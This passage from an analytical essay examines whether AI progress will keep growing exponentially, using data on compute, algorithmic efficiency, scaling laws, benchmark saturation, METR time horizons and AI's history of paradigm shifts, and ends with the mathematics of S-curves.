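| AI computing capacity added each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |
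| Compute spending at OpenAI | 3× | 8 months |
| Compute spending at Anthropic | 4× | 6 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 6× | 5 months |
| Price of a fixed level of performance | Falls 9-fold to 900-fold | 5 weeks to 4 months |
| Ability of the best models | +0.55 units | Undefined |

### Compute and spending

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity added by new AI chips each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

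Total AI computing capacity has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, though that average includes the surge of 2023. If quarterly additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will eventually slow to that rate, because recent chips will make up most of the capacity.

Even the measured growth in computing capacity depends on the unit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year when measured in calculations, but 4.6-fold when measured by how much work AI agents could do on the chips. That work also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data.

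Most of this growth has come from companies buying more chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Where do the efficiency gains come from?

Ho and colleagues scored 179 models with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They combined the trend in ability with data on training compute to separate the gains due to better software from those due to more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI's summary of the paper, reports that the training compute developers need to reach the same ability falls about sixfold each year.

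Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He supported this with previously undisclosed figures from Anthropic. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about five times that amount in 2025. So Anthropic's models kept improving without record-sized training runs.

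Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. An earlier paper by Ho and others found about threefold a year for pretraining between 2012 and 2023. At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. A reader of the version posted on the forum LessWrong objected that this result depends mainly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could match them with much less compute, which makes progress look faster than it was among the most efficient models.

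More basically, the gain may depend on how much compute a developer has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small language models with one improvement removed at a time. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Ho and others had earlier found a far larger gain, 22,000-fold, for 2012 to 2023.

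Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes and found that the benefit of one change, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, grew with scale. The LSTM is an older network design that processes text one word at a time. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gives a gain of about 350-fold from the switch. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 by correcting a mistake about how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

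If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the apparently smooth progress in algorithms came from one change in network design, whose benefits grew as companies bought more compute. Genewein and colleagues instead credit many small changes. The largest models Gundlach and colleagues tested had only 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate a long way to get their figures for 2023. They also left out reinforcement learning and everything after 2023.

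Their argument about measurement doesn't depend on the extrapolation being exact. Suppose developers adopt a design that is always twice as efficient as the ordinary Transformer and train ever larger models with it. Efficiency doubles once and then stays flat when measured against the ordinary Transformer, but it appears to rise by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as models get bigger. A chart of algorithmic efficiency can therefore show exponential growth even when researchers are discovering nothing new.

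### The price of a fixed level of ability

Price resembles computing power per dollar more closely, since it measures what a buyer gets for the money. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level and the test. A rate of decline in AI prices therefore means little without the level of performance it refers to.

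Prices can also fall because companies accept lower profits or because chips get cheaper. In a separate paper, Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects by looking only at open models, which many competing companies can offer, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining gain was about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of this to distillation, in which developers use a large model to train a small one. Distillation makes an existing ability cheaper to use, but it needs a better large model to copy, so falling prices are weak evidence that the best models will keep improving.

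The same post gives an example of how the causes combine. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, the programmer Andrej Karpathy could train a model that matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The post's rough guess is that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning algorithms by 5, software tuned to the chips by 2.5 and better training data by 8, which together make 600. Better data, the largest factor in this guess, has no obvious counterpart in the history of transistors.

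### Splitting a year's growth

Forecasters often combine the inputs into effective compute, the amount of compute that an older method would need to match a new model:

effective compute = spending × calculations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose training compute grows fivefold in a year, the average annual rate since 2020 according to Epoch AI, and chips come to do 1.49 times as many calculations per dollar. Spending must then grow about 3.4-fold (5 / 1.49), which is between the growth rates of compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic. If algorithms also become six times as efficient, effective compute grows 30-fold that year.

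Because the three factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total growth. Spending's share, for example, is ln 3.4 / ln 30, or 36%. The last column repeats the calculation with a threefold gain from algorithms. The shares don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share if algorithms gain 6× | Share if algorithms gain 3× |
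|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.4 | 36% | 45% |
| Calculations per dollar | 1.49 | 12% | 15% |
| Algorithms | 6 or 3 | 53% | 41% |

Only calculations per dollar closely resemble Moore's law, and they contribute the least. Spending contributes about three times as much, but it can't grow 3.4-fold a year for long.

The split is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude have typically been too high. If the error is larger for recent models, training compute has grown more slowly than people think, and algorithms account for more of the progress. It's also easy to count the same gain twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* imagines a company that adds chips, finds that they spend more time waiting for one another, and fixes the problem. The company might call this an algorithmic gain, but an outsider has already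 counted the new chips as if they were running at full capacity.

If budgets stopped growing and nothing else changed, effective compute would still grow about ninefold a year using the higher estimate of algorithmic progress and 4.5-fold using the lower one. But algorithms would probably improve more slowly too. Gundlach and colleagues report that some of the gains they measured appear only as training runs get bigger. Researchers also need compute to test new ideas, and Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

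Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and they derive from this that the two growth rates must be proportional. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of time horizons. The model assumes there is no runaway process in which AI improves its own software without more chips. That assumption was harder to accept by November 2026, when OpenAI was reporting that AI had made a meaningful contribution to the design of its latest models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

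### How long can the inputs keep growing?

Money is the clearest limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year and argues that building computing capacity any faster would require dramatic economic changes. Even the current pace is hard to sustain. If capacity additions grow 2.5-fold a year and chips improve 1.49-fold, spending on chips has to grow about 1.7-fold. If total spending grew at that rate from $1 trillion, it would pass $13 trillion in five years, more than a third of current annual US economic output. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest cloud companies were on course to spend more on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. They can't cover the difference indefinitely by borrowing or drawing on savings.

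Leading AI developers can outgrow the world's supply of computing for a while, because they use less than half of it. Suppose a developer has 10% of the supply, and its computing grows fivefold a year while the supply grows 2.5-fold. Its share would double every year, reaching 80% after three years, and in the fourth year it would need more computing than exists. From then on it could grow no faster than the supply.

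Electric power is another limit. The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*, and the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. If both trends describe similar sites, computing per watt has doubled about every two years, much like transistor counts. The rest of the growth comes from building sites that draw more power. By January 2026, the power capacity of the world's AI data centres was comparable to New York State's peak demand.

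Memory has also been a bottleneck. Epoch AI found that AI chip output in 2025 was limited by the supply of fast memory and of advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit, and not by the supply of the processors themselves. Smaller transistors would therefore not have removed the bottleneck. Companies can build more memory factories and power stations, so these limits may delay growth without ending it.

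### Why scaling laws imply diminishing returns

Slower growth in compute matters because of the shape of scaling laws. Early work on language models found exponents close to 0.05, which gives

reducible error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

To halve the reducible error, a developer has to multiply compute by 2^(1/0.05), which is 2^20, or about a million. Halving it again takes another factor of a million. Without better chips or algorithms, a training run that halved the reducible error of a $100 million run would cost $100 trillion, roughly the yearly output of the world economy.

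The result is very sensitive to the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 in their own experiments, and they cite another study that found 0.154 with different data. Halving the error takes about 1,700 times the compute if the exponent is 0.093 and about 90 times if it is 0.154. Both are far less than a million times, but each halving still takes many times more compute than the last.

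Diminishing returns to compute don't have to mean slower progress over time. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, the reducible error falls by a constant percentage each year. With an exponent of 0.05, fivefold annual growth in compute cuts the error by 7.7% a year, and 2.5-fold growth cuts it by 4.5%. If a company instead added the same amount of compute every year, the annual percentage reduction would shrink towards zero.

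### How can a small fall in error bring a large gain in ability?

In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' pretraining error on text they had not been trained on. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) compares these errors with what each model could do. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, had an error of about 0.99. GPT-4, which could usefully reason in steps, had an error of about 0.91. A later model with an error of about 0.76, only 23% lower than GPT-3.5's, began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

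One reason is that the error is an average over every word, and most words are easy to predict. In a long mathematical proof, a few steps may decide whether the argument works, while the rest are routine. A model that learns to get those steps right gains an important ability, but its average error hardly changes.

Small differences in reliability also add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes the task 5% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore make a score on a fixed set of long tasks jump. But this effect can't fully explain rapid growth in the time horizon. Under these assumptions, the number of steps a model can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the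 error rate only doubles the task length.

Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, which leaves its pretraining error unchanged. According to IT之家, Kaplan compared the errors of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining error | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
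| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest error of the four and only the third-highest score.

Pretraining error and ability can therefore follow different trends. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the error of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar errors although they came out almost three years apart. Someone who tracked only pretraining error would have seen almost no progress while models were getting much better at reasoning.

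The acceleration in 2026 may not be as sharp as it looks. OpenAI measured the error on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI attributes the faster fall in error mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automated research.

Pachocki expects more abilities to appear when the error reaches about 0.7, but he doesn't know which ones. He also accepts that the abilities that appeared at earlier error levels were hard to foresee. So even a reliable forecast of pretraining error would leave a lot of uncertainty about what models will be able to do.

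### Do shrinking gains on a benchmark show a slowdown?

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that AI research is already yielding diminishing returns. The yearly gain on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

The shrinking gains are poor evidence of slowing ability, because no model can score more than 100% on MMLU. Ho and colleagues model a benchmark score as an S-curve:

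score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α sets how quickly the score rises with ability. Suppose α is 1 and ability rises by exactly one unit a year:

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 27% | – |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 95% | 7 |
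| 5 | 4 | 98% | 3 |

The yearly gain falls from 23 points to 3, even though improvement in ability never slows. Near the top of a test, the share of wrong answers is more informative than the gain in score. In this example, that share falls by more than half in each of the last two years. Real tests can be even less informative there, since some of the remaining "wrong" answers may be errors in the test itself.

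A benchmark with scores near the maximum can't show that ability is still rising, either. Harder tests are needed for that. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from Epoch AI, reports that the combined index, which includes harder tests, rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. El Louadi's point about spending is stronger, because progress did require rapidly growing resources, as scaling laws predict.

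METR's measurements hit a similar ceiling. In April 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR could only place one model's time horizon between 5 and 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks.

Even a combined index doesn't settle whether ability grows exponentially. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the ability of the best models has risen linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the difference between scores is meaningful but their ratio is not. Ho and colleagues also give a formula for converting scores into time horizons, and it fits METR's data fairly well. By that formula, GPT-5's time horizon is about 48 times GPT-4's, and the linear rise in scores becomes an exponential rise in time horizons, which double about every four months.

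## Has AI already moved from one paradigm to another without slowing?

AI has changed its basic methods several times since the 1950s, and the early changes were slow. Funding collapsed twice, and neural networks became dominant more than fifty years after they were first demonstrated. When developers added reasoning training in 2024, progress sped up on most measures. But pretraining was still producing gains at the time, so this is weak evidence about what happens when a method stops producing them.

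### Rules, learning and two AI winters

In the late 1950s and 1960s, most AI researchers wrote programs that searched through possible moves in games. They learned little from this work about problems that depend on knowledge of the world, such as medical diagnosis. Expert systems, which flourished from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s, stored specialists' knowledge as IF/THEN rules. One of them, Mycin, diagnosed blood infections.

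*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* describes how each paradigm had a limitation that the next one eased. Getting rules from experts could take years, and rules that made sense separately often gave bad results together. Machine learning programs, which spread from the late 1980s, found relationships in the data instead. But people still had to turn the raw data into a form the program could use, for instance by noting that a scan showed inflammation. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, removed most of that work because the networks could take in images, sound and text directly.

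AI's history fits Kurzweil's pattern in the order of events but not in their timing. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and Britain ended most of its support for the field. The US military's research agency also cut back in the mid-1970s. Funding recovered around 1980 with the commercial success of expert systems, then fell again after 1987, when the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed. Researchers call these periods of reduced funding AI winters.

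Neural networks took the longest to become dominant. In 1958, Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated a simple one that learned from examples, and the standard way to train networks with several layers became widely known in 1986. But neural networks took over only after AlexNet's success in 2012. Someone who predicted in 1987 that a better method would replace expert systems would have been right, but might have waited 25 years for the one that now dominates.

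The AI winters fit poorly with Kurzweil's explanation of why new paradigms appear. He expected a stalled method to create pressure to research alternatives, but in AI, disappointed funders twice withdrew money that would have paid for that research. His second feedback loop, in which success attracts resources, can also work in reverse, when failure drives them away.

Cheaper computing did much to make neural networks practical at scale. They needed chips that do many calculations at once, as well as data, which the internet supplied. By Nordhaus's estimates, the cost of computing fell roughly two-million-fold between 1985 and 2006. This favours the hardware version of the argument over the capability version, since steady progress in chips made an old idea workable after AI researchers had failed to make it work on earlier machines.

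The early successors also had to start almost from nothing, because neural networks couldn't directly use Mycin's rules. AI is now far better funded than in 1973 or 1987, so a future gap might well be shorter, but the field's history doesn't support assuming there would be no gap.

### Did reasoning models speed up progress?

Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), looked for a change of pace in four measures of ability:

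- the Epoch Capabilities Index, with data back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school competitions to the very difficult FrontierMath
- an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning programs and get only five attempts at each problem

It fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is ability, t is time, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the data.

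| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Can jump and then change |
| Line with a possible bend | One line, or two that meet | Changes once at most |
| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises very gradually |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
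| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Because the time horizon was already on a logarithmic scale, the exponential curve for that measure is Kurzweil's double exponential.

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the early data only, compared its predictions with later results, added one more data point and repeated the test. It judged the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. Its broad conclusions held across four versions of the data, including one with only record-setting models and one with only the main releases from three large companies.

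Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, the two separate lines predicted best, with reasoning models jumping once and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

This is good evidence that progress sped up but weaker evidence of how. Several of the steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. Two lines suggest a change of paradigm, in which a new method has its own faster trend, whereas a smoothly rising pace could come from many small improvements. Developers also used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies used more computing power on each answer, all within a few months. A separate analysis by Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 on its index, five months before the first reasoning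 models, and to October 2024 on the time horizon.

Progress may have paused before speeding up. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and 13 months later the best score was only 127.3. Over the next 19 months, the best score rose to 154.0. But GPT-4's score is very uncertain, with a range of 115 to 133, so the apparent pause could be a measurement error.

The acceleration may also be narrower than it appears, because the three measures that show it concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check most answers. But WeirdML, the measure that doesn't show it, also consists of automatically scored programming tasks, so easy checking can't be the whole explanation. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow few attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from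 before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change of pace.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, point out that the gains came largely without bigger training runs. On FrontierMath, for instance, the best score rose from about 10% to 25% between January and October 2025. They infer that developers still have clever techniques to discover. This is a small-scale form of the capability version of the argument, and it has the same gap. Finding one valuable technique shows that such techniques can exist, but not that there are more to find.

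### Task lengths from 30 seconds to 12 hours

METR's time horizon chart is the closest thing AI has to Moore's plot of components per chip. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares the two and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's scores. AI companies may therefore be starting to treat the chart as a target, as chipmakers did with Moore's law.

To place a model on the chart, METR gives it six attempts at each task and checks for cheating. It then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes people time t:

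chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, where the chance is 50%, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also gives the length at which a model succeeds with any other probability p:

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If β were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on three-hour tasks.

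METR's original estimate, published in March 2025, was that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and found faster growth in recent years:

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
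| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The figure for the whole period still uses the old estimates for models from before 2023. The estimates depend on the choice of tasks. With the new tasks, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, but METR could only place it between 5 and 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

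Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects the estimated length of AI time horizons much more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

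The time-horizon scale may also have exaggerated the jump to reasoning models in 2024. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's time horizon was 4 minutes and o1's was 40, so the jump between them covered most of that easier range. The other two measures that accelerated don't have this problem, however.

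Reinforcement learning did not produce a leap every time developers scaled it up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says he had thought a large increase could bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but the best models reached a little over two hours. He estimated that the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 210 days historically, which is faster but not a leap. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending, because companies would find it much harder to multiply a large budget quickly than a small one.

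### No slowdown by late 2026

That slowdown had not appeared at Anthropic by October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI helping with the research.

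If METR is right, better tools caused this acceleration, as in Kurzweil's first feedback loop, and no new paradigm was needed. Outsiders would struggle to check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations. The AI assistance may also have led to new training methods that Anthropic has kept private.

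OpenAI has published figures on the work its own researchers do. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of AI agents working alone changed as follows:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success varied widely by type of work. In one breakdown, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

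In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from such data that METR's chart and forecasts based on it badly overstate what AI can do in real work. He has a strong case about the level of AI's ability. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, eight months after a public model had reached 12 hours on METR's tidier tasks.

He also argues that the horizon on real work, measured by the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, is growing much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. OpenAI's figures for lower success rates show faster growth. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. So the length of task they could do at a given success rate in that range more than doubled in seven months, which at least matches METR's original trend.

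Newsroom America reports a similar contrast in METR's November update. AI abilities kept growing exponentially on some tasks, but models were weaker at work that needed judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the faster trend that began around 2024 has continued, but it still doesn't cover every ability that AI research needs.

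### An addition to pretraining, not a replacement

Reasoning training builds on pretraining instead of replacing it, so developers did not have to wait for a new, initially weaker method to match the old one. This helps explain why progress didn't slow.

Pretraining, the old method, had not stopped producing gains either. GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, scored about nine points above the first GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index, and Amodei was still reporting gains from pretraining in 2026. The closest parallel among other technologies is DNA sequencing, where a new method accelerated progress that had not stalled. In 2024, AI developers found a valuable second method while the first still worked, which doesn't show that they can find one under pressure, after the first has stopped working.

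Both methods also depend on large neural networks, the same kinds of chips and the knowledge that models absorb from text. A limit on any of these could slow both methods, so having two gives less protection against a slowdown than it would if they were independent.

The move to parallel chips after 2004 resembles AI's move to reasoning training more closely than the move from tubes to transistors does. Chipmakers kept silicon and found another way to use it. Parallel chips mostly helped with work that could be split up, much as reasoning training has helped most where answers are easy to check. But chipmakers changed course because clock speeds had already stalled, which is a harder test than AI has yet faced.

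### How many paradigms has AI had?

Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis holds that clever techniques matter little. If it is right, AI may have had only one paradigm since 2017. Amodei wrote the hypothesis down when researchers were treating robotics, game playing and reasoning as separate problems, and he told Patel that he has seen little since that contradicts it.

Amodei sees pretraining and reinforcement learning as similar in how skills spread, as well as in their steady returns. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other text, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to handle tasks it had not been trained on. He expects skills from reinforcement learning to spread more widely too as developers extend it from mathematics contests to many kinds of work, and says they are already carrying over to tasks without checkable answers.

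Patel raised an objection with Amodei based on the views of Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. A system that learned as people do would not need billions of dollars' worth of data, computing and specially built exercises to learn to use a spreadsheet. On this view, developers are scaling the wrong thing and AI still lacks its most important method. Amodei accepted that models need trillions of words, far more than any person sees, and called this a genuine puzzle. But he guessed that it wouldn't matter, partly because a trained model can learn quickly from material within a single long session.

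If Amodei is right, AI may not have changed paradigms recently, though his own January 2025 essay counted the shift to reinforcement learning as a new paradigm. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* instead separates general-purpose models such as GPT from earlier deep learning, because one model can now do many tasks it wasn't specifically trained to do.

In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and doubt that benchmark curves can answer this. Epoch AI's results partly support their doubt, because two separate trends predicted the scores about as well as a single accelerating one.

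The count depends on how large a change has to be:

| What counts as a new paradigm | Changes in AI since 2012 | What the record can show |
|---|---|---|
| A different basis for the whole system, such as learned networks in place of written rules | None | How long one paradigm can last |
| A new kind of training to scale up | One or two, including reasoning training in 2024 | That a new method can add to one that still works |
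| Any technique that improves results | A great many | That researchers keep finding improvements, most of them small |

Paradigm changes in AI should be counted by the same standard as those in computing. Kurzweil counted only changes in the basic component, such as from tubes to transistors, and left out changes in chip design. By a similarly strict standard, AI's main precedent is the move from written rules to neural networks, which took decades and included two funding collapses. By the loosest standard, AI changes methods constantly with little interruption, but chipmakers also went through many techniques within Kurzweil's fifth paradigm. Frequent small changes like these can keep a paradigm going for a long time, but they are not evidence that another will be ready when it ends.

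## Can the data show in advance when an exponential will flatten?

An S-curve's ceiling has almost no effect on its early part, so measurements of steady growth are little help in predicting when the growth will end. In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and found that its turning point had already passed. Newer models soon exceeded the curve's ceiling. But the same data can't establish that exponential growth will last, either.

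### How S-curves add up to an exponential

Kurzweil claims that technology improves exponentially because one S-curve follows another. The arithmetic works if the curves are regular enough. Suppose each new method has a ceiling c times as high as the last one's and reaches its midpoint Δ (delta) years later. Method number n then contributes

Sₙ(t) = cⁿ / (1 + e^(−r(t − nΔ)))

where r is the initial growth rate, the same for every method. Each curve is a copy of the one before, c times as tall and Δ years later, so Sₙ(t + Δ) = c × Sₙ₋₁(t). Adding up an endless series of such curves gives a total F with the property

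F(t + Δ) = c × F(t)

The total grows by a factor of c every Δ years. That is ln c / ln 2 doublings, so

doubling time = Δ × ln 2 / ln c

If c is 10 and Δ is 9 years, the doubling time is about 2.7 years, which matches the long-run doubling time of chip density across its successive waves.

The initial growth rate r doesn't appear in the formula, although each curve has to start out growing faster than the total. But r affects how evenly the total grows. If each curve at first doubles about every eight months, the total grows 1.8-fold in the three years after a midpoint, 1.5-fold in the next three and 3.9-fold in the three after that.

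If one successor arrives five years late and delays the later ones by the same amount, growth eventually returns to its old rate, but the total stays below the old trend by a factor of 10^(5/9), or about 3.6. If no successor arrives, the total levels off about 11% above the last method's ceiling, because the earlier methods still contribute.

The calculation assumes that good successors keep coming, which is the point in dispute about AI. If each ceiling were only three times as high as the last, the doubling time would be 5.7 years. If every ceiling were the same height, the total would grow roughly in a straight line.

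### Why early data can't fix the ceiling

Long before its midpoint τ, an S-curve with ceiling K is approximately

f(t) ≈ K × e^(−rτ) × e^(rt)

Early in the curve, the ceiling K and the midpoint τ affect the values only through the combination K × e^(−rτ), where r is the early growth rate, so early data can't separate them. A curve with ten times the ceiling looks the same at first if its midpoint comes ln 10 / r later. For example, if a time horizon doubles every seven months, a trend that will level off at 10 hours starts out like one that will level off at 100 hours and has its midpoint about 23 months later.

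Later measurements carry some information about the ceiling, but only if they are very accurate. Suppose the best time horizon is 1 hour today and 4 hours in a year. On an S-curve, 1/f equals 1/K plus a term that shrinks by a constant factor each year, so one more measurement a year later is enough to calculate K:

| Third measurement | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 28 hours |
| 14 hours | 64 hours |
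| 15 hours | 136 hours |
| 15.5 hours | 280 hours |
| 16 hours | None |

Lowering the third measurement from 15.5 hours to 14, a change of about 10%, cuts the ceiling from 280 hours to 64. Real estimates of time horizons are far less precise than that. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR says it doesn't fit S-curves to its chart because the results are this sensitive and because there was no sign that growth was slowing.

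A slowdown is hard to detect even while it is happening. At the midpoint of an S-curve, the growth rate has halved, so a doubling time of 7 months has become 14. Suppose METR measures the time horizons of seven new models, one every two months, over the year around the midpoint, and its estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.5. The measured growth rate should be about half the old one, but errors of that size would produce an apparent slowdown at least this large about one time in ten even if growth had continued at its old pace. By the time the evidence was convincing, the time horizon would already be more than halfway to its ceiling.

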